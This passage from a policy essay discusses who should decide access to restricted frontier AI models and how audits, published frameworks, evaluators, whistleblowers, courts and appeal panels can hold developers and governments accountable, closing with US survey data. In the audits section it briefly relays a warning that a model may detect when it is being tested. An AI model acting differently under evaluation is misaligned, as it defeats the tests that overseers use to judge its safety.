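The prospect of review can also improve decisions beforehand. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will. An official who expects to publish the evidence against a model in a month has a reason to check it now. But review cannot undo a mistaken release of open weights, so urgency is a better reason to pause a model than to release one.

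### Keeping the decision secret

Officials often want to keep a decision secret after the rush is over. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for decisions they don't know about, but some policies fail if officials announce the details. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson allows a decision to be secret if the rule permitting the secrecy was itself decided in public. School examinations work roughly this way. Pupils do not see the questions beforehand, but everyone knows the rule and the reason for it.

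A legislature could apply this idea to AI by openly debating what decision-makers may keep secret. It might let them withhold the instructions for a bypass but require them to disclose that the bypass exists, who ordered the restriction and when it will end.

The June 2026 executive order partly meets this standard because it openly provided for a classified threshold, although the public had no part in adopting that rule. The White House's unpublished framework is a harder case. Congress openly passed the Freedom of Information Act, including the exemptions officials now rely on. But those exemptions justify secrecy only if the withheld pages contain the kinds of information they cover, and so far officials themselves have judged whether they do.

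Thompson's solution also works better within a country than across borders. Even if Americans openly agree on what their government may hide, a Kenyan bank has no part in that agreement.

Another defence of secrecy is that people speak more freely in private. When the British government refused to release Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war, it argued that ministers must feel able to challenge one another. OpenAI could make the same argument about its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on Astra, which it has not published. But Eric Lane, Frederick Schwarz and Emily Berman argue, in work discussed by the Federation of American Scientists, that secrecy may make dissenters more reluctant to speak and leaders more willing to silence them.

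Their suggestion is also partly conjecture, but a decider could allow for both possibilities by keeping the discussion private and later publishing how many members disagreed and why, without naming them. An employee could then speak freely, and executives would know that they could not hide disagreement.

### Leaving people better off

Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought political authority is generally legitimate as long as the state secures enough peace and public benefit. An example with invented numbers shows how far a similar argument can justify restricting a model.

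Suppose a new model is very good at finding software flaws. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, attacks do 10 units of harm to each of three groups: approved partners, other firms at home, and firms abroad. The developer could instead restrict the model to its partners for 90 days while they find flaws and publish fixes. The partners repair their own systems first, so the harm to them falls to 2. Other firms at home install the fixes fairly quickly, and the harm to them falls to 8. But attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and firms abroad are slower to install the fixes, so the harm to them rises to 12.

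The table compares these options with two ways of helping the firms abroad.

| Option | Approved partners | Other firms at home | Firms abroad | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate general release | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 90-day restriction | 2 | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| Restriction, with partners paying firms abroad 3 units | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Restriction, with fixes sent abroad before publication | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 |

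The plain restriction reduces total harm by 8 units, but it leaves the firms abroad 2 units worse off without their consent. Someone who cared only about the total would still choose it over immediate release.

The total also depends on the developer's advance estimates. If the other two figures are right, the restriction reduces total harm only if firms abroad suffer less than 20 units. Those firms know better than the developer how long they take to install a fix, so leaving them out of the decision also makes a mistake more likely.

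The partners could compensate the firms abroad for their loss. The restriction spares the partners 8 units of harm and adds 2 units to the harm the firms bear, so any payment worth more than 2 and less than 8 units would leave both groups better off than immediate release. After a payment of 3, the partners bear 5 units of harm and the firms bear 9.

But the partners must actually pay. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually compensate them. It is a Pareto improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The plain restriction meets the Kaldor–Hicks standard, but a bank in Nairobi that never receives the money is still worse off. Payment is also a poor remedy for some harms. If an attack delays surgery at a foreign hospital, a cheque to the hospital does not compensate the patient.

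Earlier access is a better remedy in this example because it prevents some of the harm. Suppose the developer sends the fixes to firms abroad two weeks before publishing them, which reduces the harm to those firms from 12 to 8. More people then know about the flaws, so a leak is more likely, and the harm to each other group rises by 1. Every group is still better off than under immediate release, and total harm falls to 20.

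This option also weakens the case for the plain restriction, because Lazar holds that good results can excuse objectionable power only when no better means would achieve something comparable.

Even if every group is better off, the developer has not shown that it had the right to choose. The developer chose immediate release as the starting point for all these comparisons. The firms abroad could instead compare their position with one in which nobody released the model and attackers could not use it against them. They would then ask for compensation for all 8 or 9 remaining units.

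People do not consent to an authority merely by benefiting from it. John Locke thought that people consent to a government when they enjoy what it provides. Estlund replies that people could then consent without realising it, although the purpose of requiring consent is to let them decide. A foreign bank can install an early fix without agreeing that the developer should decide who gets the next model.

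The developer might answer that the firms abroad would be wrong to refuse such a good arrangement. Estlund thinks a wrongful refusal can sometimes be void. If you owe me a favour and I badly need help cleaning my garage, you may have a duty to work under my direction even if you refuse. But he limits this to duties to follow instructions. If you wrongly refuse to lend me your car, I still may not take it. Exposing a bank to attacks is closer to taking the car than to directing someone's work.

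We also can't tell from the numbers who was entitled to decide. A developer, a government and an international panel could each run the restriction with early fixes and get the same 3, 9 and 8, so that entitlement must depend on something other than the results.

### Which limits each view could accept

People who disagree about who should decide could still accept some of the same limits on whoever does. The table lists what each view would allow, as inferred from the reasons behind it.

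| View | A time limit | Reasons given afterwards | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts may decide because they know best | Yes, because outsiders catch up as they study the model | Yes, apart from details that would help attackers | Yes, if the reviewers have comparable expertise |
| Urgency permits action without consultation | Yes, and a short one | Yes, as soon as there is time to write them down | Yes, after the decision takes effect |
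| Good results are enough | Yes, if the decider can renew the restriction while the danger lasts | Only if publishing them does more good than harm | Yes, to compare the predicted harm with the actual harm |
| The decider needs public authorisation | Yes, until an authorised body can decide | Yes, but reasons alone do not give the decider authority | Yes, if the public has authorised the reviewers |

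A renewable time limit should be the easiest of the three to agree on, because the decider must make its case again when the limit expires. It is harder to agree on what happens when a reviewer concludes that the decider was wrong. Someone who trusts expertise could treat the finding as advice that the developer may reject. Someone who thinks the decider needs public authorisation would object that a developer who can reject the finding still has the final say without that authorisation.

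## Audits, published reasons and appeals

A reviewer who finds that a developer or a government made the wrong decision can do little without evidence and some power to act on it. Rost borrows a three-part test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what the decider did, a competent body must be able to make the decider justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost thinks American regulation of medical devices that use AI passes all three parts. The Food and Drug Administration examines a device before it goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can recall the device. Most American checks on frontier models pass only one or two parts.

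### Published frameworks and reports

California's frontier transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. After a serious safety incident, a developer has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

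Because a developer must follow its own framework, the promises in it are legally binding until the developer changes them. If OpenAI broke its framework in August, when it paused only part of its work on Astra, California's attorney general could ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. A hospital or a rival could not bring that case. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

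Members of the public can report a safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services but have no right to see reports that others file. They can read the documents that developers publish, though developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

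Disclosure can also mislead when the company chooses what to disclose. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites evidence that what social media companies included in their political advertising archives influenced what journalists covered during elections. AI developers' reports could have the same effect. These reports describe tests for biological and cyber dangers in detail, so outsiders argue about those tests, and few people ask how many applicants the company refused access.

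### Independent audits

An audit lets someone other than the developer check the developer's claims. Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits of developers. The public can use an auditor registry, such as California's, to find out who the auditors are, but being listed does not show that an auditor is competent or independent.

An auditor can usually see internal records that the public cannot, but only within the scope of the audit. The auditor then reports its findings, and someone else must decide how to respond. If the report goes only to the developer, a critical finding may change nothing.

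Money is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Cohen and Suzor draw on such scandals to suggest that AI auditors should not sell other services to the companies they audit, and that companies should have to change auditors periodically. They also want audit reports published, with limited redactions, so that other experts can criticise the auditor's methods as well as the developer's conduct.

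Audits also depend on other work being done first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that includes third-party audits and criticizes it as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Without agreed tests, for example, two clean audits are little help in judging which developer is safer. Even agreed tests may fail if, as Rost warns, the model can detect that it is being tested.

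### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators can follow a decision as the company makes it, whereas an auditor may arrive months later. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have raised concerns before Astra's launch like those the UK's AI Security Institute published only afterwards.

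Both pledges are voluntary, so the company decides whether to start the arrangement and can end it. An evaluator who depends on the company for office space, system access and a contract has reason to soften criticism. Seeing more of the evidence also does not give the evaluator any power over the release.

Technology companies have a poor record with advisers who displease them. Cohen and Suzor give three examples. Google closed its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owners. Members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned together because the company had not consulted them about a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

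These cases suggest that evaluators need protection from dismissal. A law could create the position, as European data protection law does for data protection officers, or an independent committee could make the appointments. Cohen and Suzor also describe a drug industry arrangement in which a production manager needs the chief executive's sign-off to overrule a bad finding from quality control. An AI company could adopt the same rule. Its chief executive could still release a model against the evaluator's advice, but would have to sign a document admitting it.

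Decision-makers need support for their decisions as well as the formal power to make them. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and he was back within days. Cohen and Suzor point out that the directors gave no clear and persuasive reasons, so their decision looked arbitrary to outsiders. An evaluator who could block a release would face the same pressure, and would need to be able to publish the reasons for blocking it.

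### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, combines several of these checks. Each company promises four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do, during training and after release, and stop them from hacking other systems
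- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will instead meet to agree on standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

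Under the Accord, the auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An alarm designed to detect only the crudest break-ins would therefore pass if it did so reliably. The findings go to the company's directors, and the published text does not guarantee that the public will see them.

Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, his task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). When the Force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, its chairs and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. The dates below are from CNA's report of the White House statement.

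| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The auditors are due a month before the standards. That order may be sensible, since an experienced auditor can help a company write better standards, but the auditor would then be checking work it had helped design. Each company's own directors also conduct the first review of compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a Semafor report that still describes the Accord as nonbinding, and the White House statement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

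A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long treated false privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised an outside audit but never commissioned one could face a similar case. But an "aim" to hold a meeting is hard to break, and the FTC's chairman helps run the task force that negotiated these terms.

The Accord also puts no check on the government. If officials leave a hospital off their list of trusted partners, the Accord doesn't give the company's auditors or directors any power to ask why.

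### Whistleblowers

Employees can prompt an investigation without waiting for an auditor. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

A whistleblower can reveal only what their job let them see, and has no power to change the decision. The threat of losing money may also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

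The law is also much better suited to reports about safety than to reports about access. Suppose a sales employee at a developer notices that the company approves its biggest customers within a week and lets applications from rural clinics expire. This may not cause any deaths, so the employee's report may not concern a catastrophic danger, and the employee is not on the safety staff. California protects employees in general when they report lawbreaking, but favouring large customers is usually legal. The person with the best evidence of unfair selection might therefore have no protection for revealing it.

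### Courts

Courts have the strongest powers of any of these checks. A judge can make a company hand over internal emails, require its executives to answer questions under oath, and order the company to act. But a court cannot start a case on its own, and it needs a legal rule to apply.

Cohen and Suzor explain why groups affected by AI often have no practical way to challenge companies in court. They may have to show that a particular company caused a particular injury, which is difficult when a new kind of harm has many causes. In some countries, they cannot sue over an injury that has not happened yet. Companies promise users little in their terms of service and may try to rule out class actions, in which many people sue together. Lawyers have little reason to take a long case that is likely to win only small damages.

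A hospital that a developer has turned down has an even weaker case, because it has no contract with the company. The US Supreme Court has held since 1919 that a business may generally choose whom it deals with. The exceptions include some monopolies and discrimination by race or religion, but they would not normally cover a refusal because the hospital has no compliance office. If officials made the decision under the June executive order, a clause in the order would deny the hospital any enforceable right.

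Freedom of information suits have a clearer legal basis, but courts can be slow. Protect Democracy requested the White House's framework in August and by the end of October had received a letter refusing to release any of it. A hospital that needs to repair its software before criminals attack cannot wait that long to see the rules, let alone to get a decision on its own application.

### What lets outsiders force a reconsideration

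Companies often respond to demands for a public say by consulting people. Cohen and Suzor accept that consultation is useful, but the company usually chooses whom to invite, which questions to ask and whether to follow the advice. Developers tend to ask for quick opinions on details after they have decided what to build. Counting preferences can also miss threats that fall mainly on a minority, because the majority may not notice them.

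Cohen and Suzor argue for contestability, so that outsiders can challenge the company as well as advise it. A challenge can correct a mistake or raise an interest that the company forgot. Even if nobody challenges a refusal, a company that expects to defend it will take more care over it.

They set out three conditions: people must be able to organise, different bodies must hold different powers, and outsiders must have information that the company does not control. Each condition leads to fairly specific design choices.

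Individual complaints are a poor way to find patterns. A clinic that is refused may think it filled in the form badly, while 30 clinics comparing their letters might find that the developer had refused them all for the same reason. Letting an association appeal on its members' behalf makes that discovery more likely and spreads the cost of appealing. Cohen and Suzor would open such channels to any group that meets objective criteria, not just invited ones. These criteria can exclude people acting in bad faith. They cite research showing that companies listen more to groups that bring in a lot of revenue.

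Groups also need a say in writing the rules. Cohen and Suzor point out that courts and tribunals can intervene only when there is a limit to enforce. Without one, a better right to sue is little use. A hospital that is refused access has no grounds for appeal if the developer reserves the right to refuse anyone "at our discretion", but it could cite a published promise to consider any hospital that can secure its accounts.

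Dividing power gives outsiders more than one place to apply pressure. Several channels together exposed Australia's robodebt scheme, an automated system that unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare. These were complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press reports that began with a whistleblower, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries, a class action and finally a Royal Commission. Persistence eventually worked, but officials pursued people for false debts for years before the government gave up.

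The third condition requires sources other than the company's own reports. Cohen and Suzor suggest public databases where anyone can report harm, and a right to request information from companies, like the right citizens have to request it from governments. European law already lets approved researchers demand some data from the largest online platforms. For vetted access, the most useful data would be the number of applications and refusals by country and type of organisation, along with the reasons for refusal and waiting times.

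Letting people challenge decisions has drawbacks, which the article partly concedes. Extra checks slow decisions down, and well-funded groups learn to use them first. According to the article, not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree. Its argument draws on democratic theory and other industries, and it calls for experiments because nobody yet knows which designs work for AI.

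### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest precedent for a body that hears outsiders' appeals against a technology company. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an independent trust to fund the Board, which makes it harder for the company to punish the Board by cutting its budget. The Board began accepting cases in October 2020.

A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board chooses which ones to hear. Its ruling on a particular post binds Meta unless following it would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt.

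The Oversight Board has used its independence, overturning Meta in 14 of the 20 cases it had decided by the end of 2021. Earlier that year it ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump but wrong to do so indefinitely, because the company's rules provided for no such penalty. Facebook then had to set a definite period, and it chose two years. This is a good example of reconsideration, because the Board made the company follow its own rules without taking over the whole decision.

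But users sent the Board more than a million appeals in the same period, so nearly all got no hearing. In the Trump case, Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and failed to mention cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts special treatment. The Board demanded a fuller account after the Wall Street Journal exposed the system using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. An oversight body that relies on the company for all its information may not know what to ask for.

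Meta also keeps control of the larger decisions. In 2023 the Board told it to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but left the accounts open. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

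An appeals body for AI access could avoid some of these problems. Even a programme ten times the size of Project Glasswing would produce far fewer appeals than a social network, so the body could hear every serious one. It would also need to be faster than the Oversight Board, which allows up to 90 days for an ordinary case. If a developer restricts a model for 90 days while its partners repair their systems, a hospital that appeals might not get access any sooner than everyone else.

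But an error by an AI panel could do more damage. Meta can usually take down a post that the Oversight Board wrongly restored, but if a panel gives a hacking tool to an organisation that criminals have infiltrated, nobody can undo the attacks that follow. A panel that decides on access therefore needs technical experts and the power to order limited rather than full access.

### A tested model and a refused hospital

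Most checks on developers cover safety matters, such as whether the company tested the model, whether the safeguards work and whether anyone has reported accidents. A hospital that has been refused a model wants to know whether the company chose fairly among applicants, which these checks don't cover. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework even if the developer had never answered the hospital's letters.

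The table shows how each check would apply to that hospital if the developer made the decision. The last column is an inference from how each check works.

| Check | Who can start it? | What could it do about the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | The developer, where the law requires it; only the attorney general can enforce SB 53 | Very little, because the required framework is about catastrophic risk |
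| Independent audit | The developer, or a law that requires one | Show whether the developer follows its access rules, if they are within the audit's scope |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | Raise the case with staff, if the evaluator hears of it |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Nothing, because the four layers cover the models and not the choice of customers |
| Whistleblower | An employee | Reveal how the developer picks its customers, possibly without legal protection |
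| Court | The hospital, if it has a legal claim | Order a remedy, but the hospital will rarely have a claim |
| Independent appeal body | The hospital | Make the developer decide again, or order access on conditions |

Safety audits could even make the hospital's position worse. An auditor who looks only at safety will criticise a developer for approving a careless customer, but has no reason to notice when it refuses a careful one. This gives a developer that wants a clean report an incentive to refuse any customer it has doubts about. Drug regulators face a similar imbalance, since the public blames them more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one.

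Auditors could reduce this bias by examining a random sample of refusals along with the approvals. They would check whether the stated reason was true and whether the company had approved any other applicant with the same fault. These checks would reveal a pattern of unfairness, but probably too late to help any one hospital. A hospital seeking a remedy for its own refusal would need a way to appeal, which is one of Daniels and Sabin's four conditions.

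### How the hospital's appeal could run

Suppose a regional hospital runs a records system that its own staff wrote. No outside company will publish fixes for it, so the hospital applies to an AI developer's vetted-access programme to search the code for flaws. The developer refuses because several hospital employees share passwords. The hospital appeals to an independent panel made up of two security experts and a former judge as chair.

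| Deadline | Step | Who sees the sensitive evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer sends its refusal, naming the rule it applied, the facts, and what would change the answer | The developer |
| Day 10 | The hospital appeals, alone or with others in the same position | The developer |
| Day 13 | The chair decides whether the hospital needs temporary help | The chair |
| Day 20 | The developer hands over its file, and the hospital gets the open part and a summary of the rest | The panel and a security-cleared advocate for the hospital |
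| Day 30 | The panel hears both sides, partly in private | The panel, the developer and the advocate |
| Day 35 | The panel gives its decision and written reasons | The same people; the hospital gets the open reasons |
| Day 42 | The developer carries out the decision | The same people |
| Day 65 | The panel publishes a version without names or technical details | The same people |

Temporary help matters because attackers could strike before the hearing. On day 13, the chair could ask an approved security firm to run the model on the hospital's code and give the hospital a list of the flaws it finds. The hospital would not have a login that it could share with others. If the list is all the hospital needs, the appeal could end there.

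If the appeal proceeds, the panel can ask whether the developer applied its published rule correctly, whether it treated similar applicants in the same way, and whether a safer form of access could meet the developer's concern. The panel should not rule on whether the model is dangerous, because the developer knows more about that and debating it again in every appeal would take months.

To answer the second question, the panel must be able to demand files about other applicants. The hospital cannot know that two large companies also had shared passwords when they applied, and that the developer gave each of them three months to fix the problem. If the panel finds this in the records, it can order the same terms for the hospital, with the security firm supervising the hospital's searches until the passwords are fixed. The hospital would then have access by day 42. If the approved partners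 had a 90-day head start that began on the day of the refusal, 48 days of it would remain.

Some evidence will be too sensitive to show the hospital. Suppose the real reason for the refusal is an intelligence agency's warning that one of the hospital's system administrators works for a criminal gang. Since 1997 Britain has handled such evidence through special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent someone in the closed part of a hearing. After reading the secret file, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with the client, which makes it hard to find out whether an innocent explanation exists. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which severely restricted their movements, must at least learn enough about the allegations to answer them.

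A summary could meet that standard by telling the hospital only that the concern involves a person with administrator rights. The hospital could then offer to limit the search to two named employees whom the panel had vetted. If even that summary would expose an informant, the panel would have to rely on the advocate, and the hospital might lose without knowing why. That would be unjust, but less so than leaving the developer as the only judge of its own secret evidence.

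A refusal for lack of capacity needs different treatment. If the developer can support only 50 partners, admitting the hospital may mean turning away a water company. The panel could check that the developer followed its published order of priority, but it should hear from the water company before changing that order.

The panel's legal basis determines which decisions it can review. A developer could create a panel by contract and promise to obey it, much as Meta did. That panel could hear an appeal from a hospital in Nairobi as easily as from one in Ohio, but it could not overrule the Commerce Department. A panel with powers from Congress could also review officials' decisions and use government facilities for the closed part of the hearing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing environments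 that no company can replicate. But Congress might not open its panel to foreigners, so hospitals abroad could still need one created by contract.

The developer should not be able to dismiss the body's members or set their pay, regardless of who creates the body. A levy on all frontier developers could fund the members' pay for fixed terms, and the members should do no other paid work for those companies.

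Such appeals would still favour access over caution, because a rejected organisation knows it was rejected and has a reason to complain, while the people endangered by an approval usually don't hear about it. If a developer approves a foreign security agency that also spies on journalists, it will not notify the journalists. A panel could correct for this by appointing a public advocate who sees every approval and can appeal for people who do not know they are at risk.

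## What the public says in surveys and deliberative forums

Few of the people affected by a release will appeal against it, so surveys are the main evidence of what they think. Surveys measure whether the public accepts a decision, which is different from whether the decision-maker had the right to make it. Most surveys cover only Americans, and most ask about regulating AI in general rather than about who may use a particular model.

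### How much oversight Americans want

In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 American adults how important it was that a "responsible entity" oversee the most capable AI systems. Of these, 78% rated it 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The word "responsible" probably raised these ratings, because few people would object to oversight by a responsible entity.

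On 18 and 19 June 2026, while Fable 5 was switched off, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about a power to stop the release of an AI system. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, and 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release. Support for the blocking power hardly varied by party, at 83% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

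Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked about a government power to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Respondents were not told who would make that finding or how large the risk had to be. Anthropic and the Commerce Department were arguing about both points that week. Someone could support the power and still think officials had misused it against Fable 5.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, finishing the day before the directive. It asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

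The questions are in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The lowest figure came from a question about government testing that included the critics' view that testing could slow American AI and give officials too much influence over private companies. The highest, 78%, came from a choice between mandatory safeguards and no regulation of developers. Most of the dispute is over policies between those two options, so the 78% is not much help in choosing one.

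On a more useful question, voters chose required over voluntary government review before release by 65% to 22%. President Trump had chosen voluntary review in his executive order eight days before the poll began, but the Institute's question about a formal review process still described such an order as something officials were "considering".

Sponsors that campaign on AI can choose questions that suit their cause, but sponsors without a cause have found much the same. Between 16 June and 19 July, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center surveyed 1,320 adults, nearly all of whom it had also interviewed in February or March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the earlier survey. The change is within the margin of error, so the dispute over Fable 5 does not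 seem to have changed opinion on regulation much.

Polls from the autumn had similar findings. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66%, up six points since December 2025. Navigator advises progressive campaigners, but 61% of the Republicans it polled also wanted more regulation. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

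Most people do not think about this often, though. When Navigator asked which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI, while 61% included inflation and the cost of living. The share that included AI had tripled since the previous December.

### Whom Americans trust

RAND also asked people whom they trusted most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer.

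Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion. It could equally mean that the respondent distrusted everyone on the list, and the survey had no separate "don't know" option to separate the two. Among people who chose a kind of institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. But operating a model is a different job from deciding who may use it. A hospital manager might trust Anthropic's engineers to run Claude and still want someone else to decide which hospitals get it.

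RAND did not offer independent experts as a choice, but they do well wherever pollsters include them. Anthropic (2026) published the largest such survey on 12 June, the day it received the directive. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. There is little reason to suspect that Anthropic slanted the question, since the result is unflattering to AI companies, including Anthropic itself.

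Companies get more support when pollsters ask about other tasks, such as testing and regulating AI. When Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, asked who should test AI systems before release, 37% of respondents included the company itself (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 54% said the technology industry should bear "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI, slightly more than said so of the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

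| Survey | Subject of the question | Companies | Federal government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% | 43% |
| Navigator Research | Trust to regulate AI (three choices each) | 21% | 33%, for a new agency | 48% |
| Verasight | Final say in disputes over safety | 16% | 49% | Not offered |
| Vigers and Lall | Testing before release | 37% | 48% | 72% |
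| Balara | "A great deal" of responsibility | 54% | 51% | Not reported |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable, because some surveys let people choose several answers. The differences still make sense, because someone who says a factory is responsible for its smoke usually means that the factory must clean it up, and would not let it set the legal limit. So the Fox result is weak evidence that voters want companies to decide.

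The support for experts is also hard to interpret. Far more people want experts to test models than trust them to make decisions about AI. The polls don't specify who would appoint the experts, and a panel that a developer chose and paid could still call itself independent. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 29% put independent watchdogs "with real power" among their top three answers, while 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm.

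Americans also have a low opinion of the politicians who would pass a law on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the spring, 52% wanted the federal government, rather than state government, to take the lead. But only 16% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute would stop states from regulating AI, which should encourage supporters of California's plan for emergency shutdowns.

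### What people made of the Fable 5 dispute

When Verasight asked about Anthropic's dispute with the government, 30% of respondents said they trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, and 14% said they trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

The 44% of respondents who took a side in Verasight's survey trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic. Verasight's headline attributed this view to Americans in general, but it describes the public as a whole poorly. Only half had heard of Claude, and 9% had used it in the past month. Party loyalty may also have affected the answers, since Republicans favoured their own administration by 38% to 9%. However, it cannot explain the whole result, because Democrats who took a side also leaned towards the government.

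More people had a view about the general rule. When asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. More people chose the government even though only the option for companies came with an argument, that they understand the technology better than regulators. Distrust of the companies' motives probably contributed, because 43% thought the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they are mainly meant to protect the public.

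These answers support giving a government the final say, but they show little about how people want it to decide. Verasight did not ask whether officials should put their evidence in writing or let the company respond before they decide. A respondent could want the government to have the final say and still strongly object to it acting on verbal evidence, as Anthropic says it did.

### What Americans think about access

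Fathom's *AI Governance* describes Americans' support for fair access to AI as "wide but shallow". People broadly agreed that everyone should share in AI's benefits, but they ranked subsidised access for schools and non-profits well below child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards. They also ranked community input in decisions about AI low, which suggests that the public is not demanding a say.

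Fathom, a non-profit, promotes independent verification of AI, so its finding that people trust third parties most supports its own programme, although other surveys agree. It has no similar interest in its finding that the public gives access a low priority. People may also give access a low priority because they have never been refused a model themselves, and a bank clerk in Ohio, for example, may not know that her bank applied for one.

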